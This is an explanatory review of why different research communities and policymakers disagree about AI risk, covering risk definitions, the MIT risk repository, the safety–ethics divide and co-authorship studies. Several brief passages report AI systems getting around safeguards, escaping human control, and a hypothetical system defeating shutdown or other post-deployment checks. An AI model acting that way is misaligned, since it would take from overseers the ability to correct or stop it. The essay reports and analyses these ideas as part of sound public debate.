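# Why computer scientists, medical researchers, social scientists and policymakers disagree about AI risk

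## What "AI risk" means and which communities study it

AI risk is the possibility of harm from building or using artificial intelligence. Computer scientists, medical researchers and social scientists study it, and policymakers have to decide what to do about it. These groups disagree about which harms matter most, what counts as evidence of them and who should make the final decisions. Some of these disagreements are about facts, while others arise because people use "AI risk" to mean different things or have different priorities.

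Researchers and regulators would look for different risks in a chatbot that answers the public's health questions. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more text. People in the field call the model general-purpose AI because it can also do other tasks, such as writing code or translating a contract. A computer scientist would probably start with the model's faults. It produces false information, its answer changes when a user rewords the question, and a determined user may get around its safeguards and obtain instructions for making a poison. A medical researcher would start with the patients, and ask how often people with chest pain stay at home after reading that it is probably heartburn, compared with people who phoned a nurse instead. A social scientist would ask who relies on the chatbot and why, whether it serves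 speakers of a minority dialect worse, and what happens to a local clinic once its managers decide that a chatbot is good enough. A regulator has to decide whether the product is a medical device, what its maker must show before selling it, and who is liable when it is wrong.

All four could be right about the same chatbot. Each could also run a sound study and learn nothing that answers the other three.

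### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, harm and risk, which everyday speech often treats as the same thing. A hazard is something that could cause damage, a harm is the damage itself, and risk is the possibility that a hazard leads to a harm. A chatbot's tendency to misstate drug doses is a hazard, and an overdose that puts a patient in hospital is a harm. For the hazard to lead to that harm, someone must ask about a dose, believe the answer and act on it, and the pharmacist must miss the error.

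No single method measures every step from a model's error to a patient's injury. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models, can show that a model gets 2% of doses wrong, but not how many people those errors injure. Hospital records can show overdoses without showing whether a chatbot contributed to them.

Engineers and insurers usually go one step further and treat risk as a quantity. They multiply the probability of each possible harm by its severity and add up the results:

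risk = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

One measure of risk multiplies the probability of a harm by its severity. Suppose, with invented figures, that a health chatbot's mistakes kill 60 people a year, and that each year there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the same model helps somebody start an epidemic that kills a million. The epidemic is the larger risk on this measure, at 100 expected deaths a year, although in almost every year nobody dies of it. Investigators could in principle count the 60 deaths, but they could not establish the 1-in-10,000 chance by counting. If that chance were 1 in a million instead, the epidemic's expected toll would fall to one death a year, and the chatbot's mistakes would be the larger risk. Much of the disagreement over AI risk is about what to do with probabilities that cannot be established by counting.

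Other people use "risk" to mean a threat to something they value, whether or not anyone can quantify it. For example, a chatbot that gives dialect speakers worse answers may treat them unfairly even if a trial could detect no injury. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) borrows a definition from the Society for Risk Analysis that is broad enough to cover such cases. It defines AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. This definition includes neither probability nor severity, and it leaves open who the occurrence is unfortunate for.

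Silva and Oduro (2026) take up that last question in *Whose Safety?*, a critique of AI safety research from the standpoint of Black studies. They argue that whoever sets the scope of "safety" also decides whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. Their example is the safety frameworks that leading AI developers publish, which define the levels of danger at which a company must add safeguards. Most frameworks set such levels for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for racial discrimination. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere.

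The arithmetic version has an obvious use, since anyone with a limited budget needs a ranking. Its weak spot is severity. Someone has to decide how many wrongly refused loans weigh as much as one death, and the multiplication buries that decision inside a number. People who speak of threats to values bring the decision into the open, but they have no agreed way to rank one threat against another, and almost any change that somebody dislikes can qualify. So a dispute that sounds like one about probabilities may really be about the severity scale, and better forecasts won't settle it. (Lawyers add another usage: in European law "high risk" is a category of AI system that brings legal duties with it.)

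Many texts on AI risk don't say which meaning of the term they use. *AI Risk: Structuring the Debate* (2026) reviewed how researchers understand it, and excluded texts that listed risks without at least briefly discussing what a risk is, because including them would have required far-reaching assumptions about what the writers meant. The review kept 81 works, 60 of them journal articles. Judging by their titles, about a dozen deal with the European Union's AI Act, where risk is a legal classification. Around eight deal with risk perception, meaning what people believe or fear. A similar number deal with catastrophe or with artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could match people at most mental work. Very few are about medicine. A psychologist and a lawyer on this list could both publish on "AI risk" without contradicting each other, because they may be studying different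 things.

### What the phrase covers: the MIT AI Risk Repository

The AI Risk Repository, a public database that Slattery and colleagues built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere, is the fullest inventory of AI risks. Through a systematic search, follow-up of citations and expert suggestions, they found 43 documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. They added 31 more that experts recommended up to December 2025. From these 74 documents they extracted 1,725 risks, keeping the original wording where they could.

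They then sorted the entries in two ways. One scheme classifies each risk by its cause, recording whether a human or an AI system brings it about, whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The frameworks show no consensus on what causes the risks. They attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to human decisions, and classify 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. They place 62% of the risks after deployment and 13% before.

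The other scheme sorts risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. These cover risks such as discrimination, misinformation, cyberattacks, job losses and AI systems that pursue their own goals. The health chatbot falls under at least six of the subdomains described on the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* It may give false information, perform unequally across groups, leak private data or work unreliably. Users may rely on it too heavily, and the website's description of this risk mentions medical emergencies. Regulators may also fail to keep up.

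The average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. This limited coverage probably explains more of the confusion than any other finding in the study, because two experts who each consult a respectable list of AI risks may be using lists that barely overlap. Failures and limitations of AI systems appear in over three quarters of the frameworks, while risks from several AI systems interacting appear in 7% and the welfare of AI systems in 3%. Frameworks can also use the same word for different things. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which refers to a model leaking sensitive training data in one framework and to freedom from government surveillance in another.

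The total of 1,725 counts entries in documents, so the same worry can appear many times, and an entry is not evidence that the harm has ever happened. The database has no estimates of likelihood or severity, so nobody can use it to rank risks by the formula above. Slattery and colleagues also left out frameworks confined to one sector, so the repository underrepresents the medical view of AI risk. They advise readers interested in medical diagnostics, for example, to consult specialised frameworks.

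### The four communities

| Community | Usual question | Where the work appears | What tends to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | What can the model do, and how does it fail? | Conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR; preprints; company reports | A score or demonstration that others can repeat on a model |
| Medical researchers | Do patients end up better or worse? | Clinical journals such as *The Lancet* and *JAMA* | A randomized trial, which assigns people by chance to use a tool or not and compares outcomes |
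| Social scientists | Who gains, who loses and who decides? | Social science journals; the conferences FAccT and AIES | Fieldwork, interviews, surveys and audits of systems in use |
| Policymakers | What should we allow, forbid or pay for? | Laws, official reports, impact assessments | Enough evidence to justify acting now and to defend the decision later |

Unlike the other three groups, policymakers mostly use evidence that others produce, and they work to deadlines. A researcher can answer "we don't know yet", but a minister who puts off signing a bill until there is more evidence has still made a decision.

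Disagreements over what counts as proof have practical consequences. In explainable AI, computer scientists built tools that show users why a model gave its answer, assuming that people would then make better decisions with it. When researchers tested the tools on people, some found that explanations made users trust the model too much and decide worse. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) cite this episode in *Studying People to Study AI* as a warning to everyone who works on AI's harms. They surveyed 93 such experts and interviewed 17. Respondents from all backgrounds agreed that the field needs more evidence about AI's effects on people, but they disagreed about which ways of studying people give valid results, and technical researchers tended to value such studies less. The wider field may well be more divided than this sample, because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly at an interdisciplinary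 conference. They sorted respondents into technical, sociotechnical (studying a technology together with the people, institutions and rules around it), governance and normative researchers. Medicine was not a category, which suggests that clinical research on AI is quite separate from these fields.

People also disagree within each of the four communities. Several of the technical researchers whom Bo and colleagues interviewed criticized reducing harm to a single score, and doubted that such scores have construct validity, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to measure. Among social scientists, an economist with payroll data and an ethnographer who has spent a year in a call centre may not accept each other's work as evidence. Clinicians can disagree over whether reading scans accurately is enough to validate a diagnostic tool, without evidence that patients live longer. A government's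 trade ministry and its medicines regulator can want opposite things from the same law.

### AI safety and AI ethics

People in these professions are also grouped under two labels, AI safety and AI ethics. In common use, AI safety is the research community concerned mainly with failures, misuse and loss of control of increasingly capable AI systems. AI ethics is the community concerned mainly with fairness, accountability and harm to people from systems already in use. A computer scientist who measures how often face recognition fails on darker skin usually counts as working in ethics, while one who tests whether a model can help build a weapon usually counts as working in safety. The labels are rough, and the thesis *Measuring the Machine* (2026) adopts them for convenience. It notes that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, is sometimes treated as a third camp and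 sometimes as part of safety or ethics.

Philosophers have asked whether "safety" should be the narrower word. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) count a project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Many safety researchers would accept that definition, which covers work on bias, privacy and misinformation. In practice, though, they often treat such work as marginal and reserve the word "safety" for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the practice to follow the definition, because the boundary of a field affects who gets funding and whom governments consult as experts.

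Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, favour joint work on shared problems such as opaque models and weak oversight, but they warn that forcing the AI safety and AI ethics communities to merge could weaken two useful lines of inquiry. They also describe the caricatures that arise when the two communities ignore each other: that safety researchers all put the far future first, and that ethics researchers deny that AI is capable of much. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found the divide between the two communities in co-authorship records.

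### From separate origins to a joint statement

Both communities took shape from the mid-2010s, but they began with different concerns. According to Bo and colleagues, AI safety began with alignment and drew on Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. AI ethics grew out of older studies of how algorithms affect society, and gained momentum when systems in use began to cause visible harm. Silva and Oduro mention the landmark cases of face analysis software that made more errors for some combinations of race and gender, and a health care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care. The two main ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, both date from 2018. Safety research has no peer-reviewed conference entirely its own, and much of it appears in preprints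 and blog posts, which is one reason academics outside the field can miss or discount it.

The disagreement became public in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Prominent ethics researchers objected that such warnings drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing. *Rolling Stone* asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, about the risks that one of those researchers, Timnit Gebru, had written about. In a reply quoted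 by Silva and Oduro, he said that smarter digital minds replacing humans was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), which criticises Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, whose chief had signed the center's 2023 statement. It appeared the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signers call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build AI that improves itself, which Anthropic itself warns could escape human control, while using a reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center's announcement also said Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*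 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), from the center's own newsletter, reports that the statement had over 1,000 signatures within a week.

The signatories would have been hard to imagine together in 2023. They include Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Rumman Chowdhury, known for work on auditing algorithms, also signed, as did Émile P. Torres, who with Gebru has traced the safety movement's ideas back to eugenics. Other signatories include law professors, novelists, mathematicians and a professor of epidemiology.

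Signers do not have to agree about AI risk. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything". The wording allows for this because it presents the danger of self-improving AI as Anthropic's own warning. Signers can object to the company's recklessness if they think the danger is real, or to its marketing if they think the danger is a fantasy. They share a distrust of the company's power and of its claim to serve the greater good.

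## Ethical arguments over which risks should come first

Anyone who divides up a research budget or drafts a law, unlike someone who signs a joint statement, has to decide which of AI's risks matters most. That decision depends not only on facts about AI but also on how much a small chance of an enormous harm should count, whether people who are already badly off have a stronger claim to protection, and whose warnings to trust.

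### The distraction argument

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* joined the critics who said that talk of catastrophe was distracting people from harm AI was already doing. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which the AI Now Institute published as an extract, argues that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs countries to compete, attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation.

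In a November 2026 interview with Mills (2026), published as *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, the Wharton business school professor Ethan Mollick said that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but that he worried "that the focus on existential risk is stealing all the attention." He wants governments to work out how to encourage AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, and fears that nobody will be able to discuss such things if the panic centres on extinction. Other critics are harsher. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds data centres and AI in warfare to the neglected harms, and notes that technology executives are growing very rich in the meantime. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks that the constant focus on the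 end of the world has made matters worse.

Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Attention, research money and legislators' time are limited.
2. Talk of catastrophe takes a share of them that would otherwise go to present harms.
3. Present harms have the better claim to that share.

Time devoted to one AI risk is unavailable for another, but a society can increase the total it devotes to AI risks. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, considers two possibilities. The first is that the two fields compete for a fixed pool of attention and money, so every gain for one is a loss for the other. The second is that alarm about AI makes people care more about its effects in general, and some of that concern could spill over to AI ethics, perhaps enough to leave it better off. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety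 side, regards which possibility is correct as an open empirical question. He reports that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially in the months after the 2023 letters. The letters may not have caused the rise, because much else changed that year, including the release of GPT-4.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, checked the mechanisms by which critics say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the alarm. Politicians also kept legislating on present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument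 is largely unsupported, although they accept that there are some trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent extinction. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and the evidence predates company heads' calls for a slowdown.

The distraction argument also assumes that present harms deserve more attention than extinction. Häggström thinks this disagreement depends largely on whether AI could really wipe out humanity. If it couldn't, money spent on preventing extinction is wasted even when it distracts from nothing, but if it could, some distraction is worth accepting. So the distraction argument cannot show by itself that extinction deserves less attention. Mollick's version largely avoids this problem, because he objects only to extinction getting all the attention.

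### What catastrophe headlines do to readers

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people worry less about AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online survey experiments from 2024, which had 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses beforehand, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

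One group of participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short introduction. Another group read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not tone. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

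The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms rose by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the smaller increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

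One result fits the distraction argument. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The larger third study did not reproduce it, and participants in that study also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's announcement that public debate should not be "either-or".

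This is good evidence against the idea that frightened readers stop caring about harms such as biased hiring software. It is much weaker evidence about how warnings affect budgets and laws, because the participants weren't handing out money or writing legislation. They could rate every harm nine out of ten, but a foundation with $10 million to give away has to choose, and so does a parliament with time for one AI bill this year. The participants also read five headlines once, while ministers and grant-makers have been hearing about extinction for years. To measure the effect on ministers and grant-makers, researchers would have to track grants and parliamentary time before and after a burst of warnings, and compare the results with a case without warnings.

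Campaigners have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that public concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, whereas warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. Their argument is about the public, and ministers may respond differently.

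### Warnings from people who profit

*Nature*'s editors also complained that company executives and technologists had come to dominate the debate. Amba Kak, the director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social consequences, told the journal that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

The reasoning, familiar from other industries, is that people with money at stake tend to see risks in ways that suit them, even when they are sincere. AI executives have a lot at stake, and many researchers depend on them for salaries or grants. On this view, neither group should have the last word on what counts as a risk or how much safety is enough. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) applied this argument to academics as well as executives in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, their reply to the pause letter, which had cited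 their earlier paper on the dangers of large language models. How far industry money shapes the field as a whole is a question for sociologists.

The suspicion grew as the companies' warnings became louder. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators thought the two companies were trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety rules. Ball goes further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI.

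Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the charge that the warnings are a marketing trick by pointing out that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Swoboda and colleagues add that the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products. AI companies also do not all take the same position. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, was sceptical of speculative predictions and said that current problems deserved full attention.

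These replies address insincerity, which is the easier half of the objection. A company head can sincerely believe a warning and still have a conflict of interest that makes them the wrong person to decide when the company must stop. Judges step aside from cases that involve their relatives, and this isn't taken as proof that they would have ruled dishonestly. But a conflict of interest is not evidence about the size of a danger, so someone who rejects a company's right to set the rules still has to find out whether its warning is true.

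### Structural critique and the charge of vagueness

Gebru and colleagues trace AI's harms to companies, the profit motive and concentrated power. Social scientists call this kind of explanation structural because it focuses on the arrangements that produced a particular model rather than on the model's faults. Gebru and colleagues object to the pause letter's phrase "powerful digital minds" partly because it hides the people responsible: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

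Critics find accounts that blame "capitalism" or "power" too vague to act on, because either could be behind almost any harm and blaming them doesn't tell anybody what to change. Häggström makes this complaint about Émile Torres, who told an interviewer that there might be little left to do except "pointing the finger" at those responsible, among them capitalism. Häggström calls this defeatism. Swoboda and colleagues find a similar weakness in arguments that blame AI's dangers on human frailty, such as recklessness or greed. Anyone can trace any technological harm to human frailty by following the decisions back far enough, so the claim is useless even though it is true.

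The charge does not fit Gebru and colleagues' statement, which makes demands a legislator could turn into a bill. They want companies to document and disclose their training data and model designs, make clear when media is synthetic, and answer for their products' output. The pause letter was arguably vaguer. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the statement, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell which systems counted as "more powerful than GPT4".

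But these demands are modest compared with the problem that critics describe. Disclosure rules would leave the largest companies about as large and powerful as before, and a critic who blames concentrated power should explain how to break it up.

Structural critics may also think the stakes are high. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, quote the law professor Ryan Calo, who said that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by speeding up inequality, corrupting information and exploiting natural resources. Such a threat is hard to assign a probability, because there may be no single event to predict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see some value in open confrontation between the two sides, since it can reveal that one works with probabilities and the other with structural accounts of harm, and can show whose evidence people treat as authoritative.

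### Price's case for taking unlikely catastrophes seriously

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone may ignore it. He thinks many people who dismiss catastrophic risk have forgotten this basic rule of safety work. Emergency departments follow it when they examine many people whose chest pain turns out to be harmless, because missing a heart attack is much worse than doing a needless examination. Criminal courts make the opposite trade-off and accept that some guilty people go free, because convicting an innocent person is the graver mistake.

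Price argues that the burden of proof should fall on people who want to set aside the threat of extinction from AI. In Price's view, the burden should depend on how harmful a mistake would be, and wrongly dismissing a real threat of extinction would be about as harmful as a mistake can be.

He gives no formula, but a simple one captures the idea. If s is the number of people a disaster would kill, and c is the smallest expected number of deaths worth investigating, then investigation is worthwhile above the probability

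p* = c / s

Suppose a hazard deserves investigation once its probability multiplied by the number of people it could kill reaches 100, an invented figure. A hazard that could kill 10,000 people would then deserve investigation at a probability of 1%, and one that could kill all eight billion would deserve it at 1 in 80 million.

Price first compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100 per launch. Price argues that AI that could threaten humanity should be far safer than that, and he suggests the record of commercial airlines, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the airline figure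 is a rate per flight, and Price does not say whether the equivalent for AI is one model, one year, or the whole history of the technology.

Price answers two objections, one of which is that nobody has solid statistics from which to calculate AI's chance of causing a catastrophe. He replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that people have to use the rough estimates they have when doing nothing is itself a choice.

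The other objection is called Pascal's mugging. A mugger without a weapon threatens a harm so vast that even a minuscule chance of it seems to justify handing over your wallet. The formula has the same weakness, since anyone who invents a larger s can push p* as close to zero as they like. Price replies that the probabilities people actually claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is fair, but the principle is then not enough by itself, because readers also have to decide whether to believe those estimates.

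Some critics think an AI catastrophe is unlikely because people would have several chances to stop a dangerous system. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument, people could decline to build the system, keep it away from weapons or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues think a system that far surpassed people at planning and persuasion could probably get past safeguards applied after it was built, so they put more trust in decisions made before then.

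Price's main example of the mistake is *Nature*'s editorial, which he and Connelly had already criticised in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). The editors contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about extinction with serious discussion of actual risks. Price objects that leading AI scientists held these fears, and that the journal could not have had the expertise to dismiss them with the certainty that such high stakes require. He calls the dismissal "little short of reckless", though he does not claim that the fears are correct. He also sees no need to choose between present and future risks, because the same regulation has to deal with both, and decisions made now may limit the options later.

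Price makes a good case that somebody should assess the risk, but he does not show that it should come first. A government could accept his principle, investigate, and still spend nearly all its money on reducing present harms. He also offers little response to the editors' complaint that executives dominate the debate.

### The claims of people who are already disadvantaged

Many ethicists believe a harm matters more when it falls on someone who is already badly off. Philosophers call one version of this view prioritarianism. Critics of talk of AI catastrophe add that the people AI is hurting now are mostly badly off already, and conclude that present harms should come first. Gebru and colleagues mention immigrants who face "digital border walls", workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering AI outputs, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills. Mitchell told Reuters that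 ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* makes a similar case on behalf of the people and the planet that AI affects today.

Some of these claims also rest on the idea that a company wrongs people when it makes money from a product it knows is hurting them. Many people think that stopping a wrong comes before insuring against bad luck. Critics also want the victims to take part in the decision. *Nature*'s editors asked for consultations on AI regulation to include communities that the technology has harmed or may harm. Even that request is disputed. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes it as an example of "standard lameness".

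Extinction would kill disadvantaged people too, but safety researchers have often obscured this by appealing to longtermism, the view that decisions today should give heavy weight to the interests of the vast number of people who might live in the future. To someone worried about this month's rent, that can sound like a reason to wait. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but no longer likes to use it in public debate. He prefers to say that everyone alive, including the people we love, may be at risk within years.

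A catastrophe short of extinction would probably also hurt some people more than others. In an engineered pandemic, people without savings or access to a doctor would be likely to fare worst. Concern for the disadvantaged is therefore also a reason to worry about some catastrophes. It supports putting present harms first only when combined with a view about how likely the catastrophes are or about the special urgency of stopping wrongs.

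### One ranking example, four rules

An example with invented numbers can help compare the arguments. A government can work on only one of two risks over the next ten years. Risk A is a 0.1% chance that AI helps to cause a disaster that kills 800 million people. Risk B is the near certainty that hospitals and insurers using AI will wrongly deny care to patients, 10,000 of whom, all poor, will die.

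The expected number of deaths from A is 0.1% × 800,000,000 = 800,000, compared with about 10,000 from B. If the chance of A is only 0.001%, the expected number falls to 8,000.

| Rule | What comes first | If A's chance is 0.1% | If A's chance is 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | The larger expected number of deaths | A | B |
| Precaution | The worst credible outcome | A | A |
| Demonstrated harm | The harm that investigators can document | B | B |
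| Priority to the disadvantaged | Wrongs already being done to people who are badly off | B | B |

Only the expected-value ranking changes, putting B ahead of A when A's chance drops below 0.00125%, or 1 in 80,000. The rule that looks most exact therefore depends on an estimate that informed people could easily disagree about by a factor of a hundred. Structured debates between forecasters suggest that some of this disagreement comes from beliefs about causes rather than from values.

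Precaution gives the same answer in both columns because 800 million deaths remain possible. It is hard to apply because it depends on what counts as "credible". Without a minimum probability, the government faces the problem of Pascal's mugger again, but to apply a minimum it has to estimate the probability after all. Demonstrated harm is the easiest rule to defend in court or in parliament, but a government that followed it strictly would never prepare for an unprecedented disaster.

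If priority to the disadvantaged means only that poor people's deaths count for more, it gives a different answer. If one in ten of A's victims would be as poor as B's, a 0.1% chance of A means an expected toll among the poor of 80,000. That is eight times B's toll, so giving poor people's deaths extra weight could not put B ahead. Someone who still ranks B first must be relying on the idea that B's patients are suffering a wrong that the government ought to stop.

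Even with a correct ranking of risks, the government would not know how to spend its money. If $100 million could prevent half the deaths from B, it would save 5,000 people. To match that in expected value, the same sum spent on A would have to lower the chance of disaster from 0.1% to about 0.0994%. Safety researchers may have good ideas for doing that, but the government would find it hard to check whether those ideas had worked.

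Governments rarely have to devote all their resources to one risk. Müller (2025), in *Short-Term or Long-Term AI Ethics?*, calls the choice between near and distant problems a false dilemma, because any rational agent considers both. Sætra and Danaher suggest borrowing the methods of corporate risk management. A chemical company has to prevent spills this year while preparing for the possible end of its business model, and it matches its effort to the level of each risk. It can also acknowledge a risk and decide to tolerate it for now. Sætra and Danaher's illustrative chart shows extinction as unlikely but extremely severe, and discrimination as less severe but very likely.

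They doubt that everyone would agree to fill in such a chart. Some critics think that scoring extinction alongside other risks already accepts the worldview of the people who warn about it. The linguist Emily Bender, one of Gebru's co-authors, has said that those people are "not natural allies" of anyone concerned with present harms. A better estimate of A's probability would not address her objection, which is to who is asking for the estimate and why.

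## What publication records show about divided research communities

Bender's remark about natural allies suggests that safety and ethics researchers seldom work together. Two large studies have examined publication records, which show who writes papers together, and both found a wide gap between the communities. The size of the gap depends a good deal on the counting method.

### How to measure a divide

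Researchers who study collaboration often draw a co-authorship network, in which each author is a point and a link joins any two authors who have written a paper together. Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group:

homophily = links within groups / all links

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla work on AI safety and write a paper together. This creates three links: Ana–Ben, Ana–Carla and Ben–Carla. Dev, Ewa and Farid, who work on AI ethics, write another paper and create three more. Carla and Dev then write a paper together, which adds a seventh. Six of the seven links are within a group, so homophily, the share of links within groups, is 6/7, or 86%. If the six people had paired up at random, it would be about 40%, because only 6 of the 15 possible pairs come from the same group.

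Carla and Dev are hard to classify because both have now worked in both fields. If a researcher labels them "mixed" and drops them from the network, only the Ana–Ben and Ewa–Farid links remain, and homophily rises to 100%. If the researcher keeps them but counts only safety–safety and ethics–ethics links as within a group, homophily falls to 2/7, or 29%.

### Who writes with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 computer science conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "racial bias" and "labor rights". About 11,800 papers matched at least one keyword, but a trial had shown that many matches would be irrelevant. They therefore used a language model to screen the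 titles and abstracts, which removed about half the papers and left 6,442 by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and each agreed with more than 90% of them.

Roytburg and Miller used keyword matches to assign each paper to a field. The 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords counted as safety, the 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords counted as ethics, and the other 609 counted as mixed. They labelled authors in the same way, using all of each author's papers, and then dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 people.

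Homophily among these authors was 83.1%. In a second network, where two papers are linked if they share an author, it was 71.2%. The safety-only and ethics-only groups are similar in size, so random pairing would give roughly 50%. The preference for one's own side is therefore strong, and much stronger than when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the labels.

However, 51% of the authors in this network are mixed. That is hard to square with Roytburg and Miller's statement that over four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on one side. The figures make sense only if the mixed authors dropped out of the calculation as a separate group. Among safety researchers' collaborations, 73.5% are with other safety researchers, and the equivalent for ethics is 68.2%. So for every link across the divide there are 2.77 safety links and 2.14 ethics links, and

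(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

This matches the overall figure, so that figure cannot include a separate category for links to mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller must have either excluded mixed authors or assigned each one to a side, and they do not say which. If they excluded them, 83.1% describes only the half of the field's regular authors who work on just one side.

"Testing" and "validation" are safety keywords, so a fairness paper that uses either word even once can count as mixed, and so can its authors. But fewer than a tenth of the papers are mixed. If nobody published on both sides and mixed papers were spread evenly, about 18% of authors with two papers would be mixed, and 39% of those with five. The actual figure is 51%, which suggests that quite a few people have written for both sides.

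Roytburg and Miller also looked for the people who connect the two communities, by tracing the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers (in the example, Ana reaches Farid through Carla and Dev). The best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of these chains. The abstract gives a similar figure for 5% of papers, but the results table counts authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4%, so a few prolific people would connect almost any two groups in this network.

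Removing the 100 best-connected authors raised homophily to 85.8%, and removing 400 raised it to 90.7%. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the connection between the fields is fragile, and point out that the top 1% of authors carried none of the chains after the first 100 removals. But the top 1% is only about 46 people, who had presumably all been removed by then, and their share of the chains also fell to zero when the labels were shuffled.

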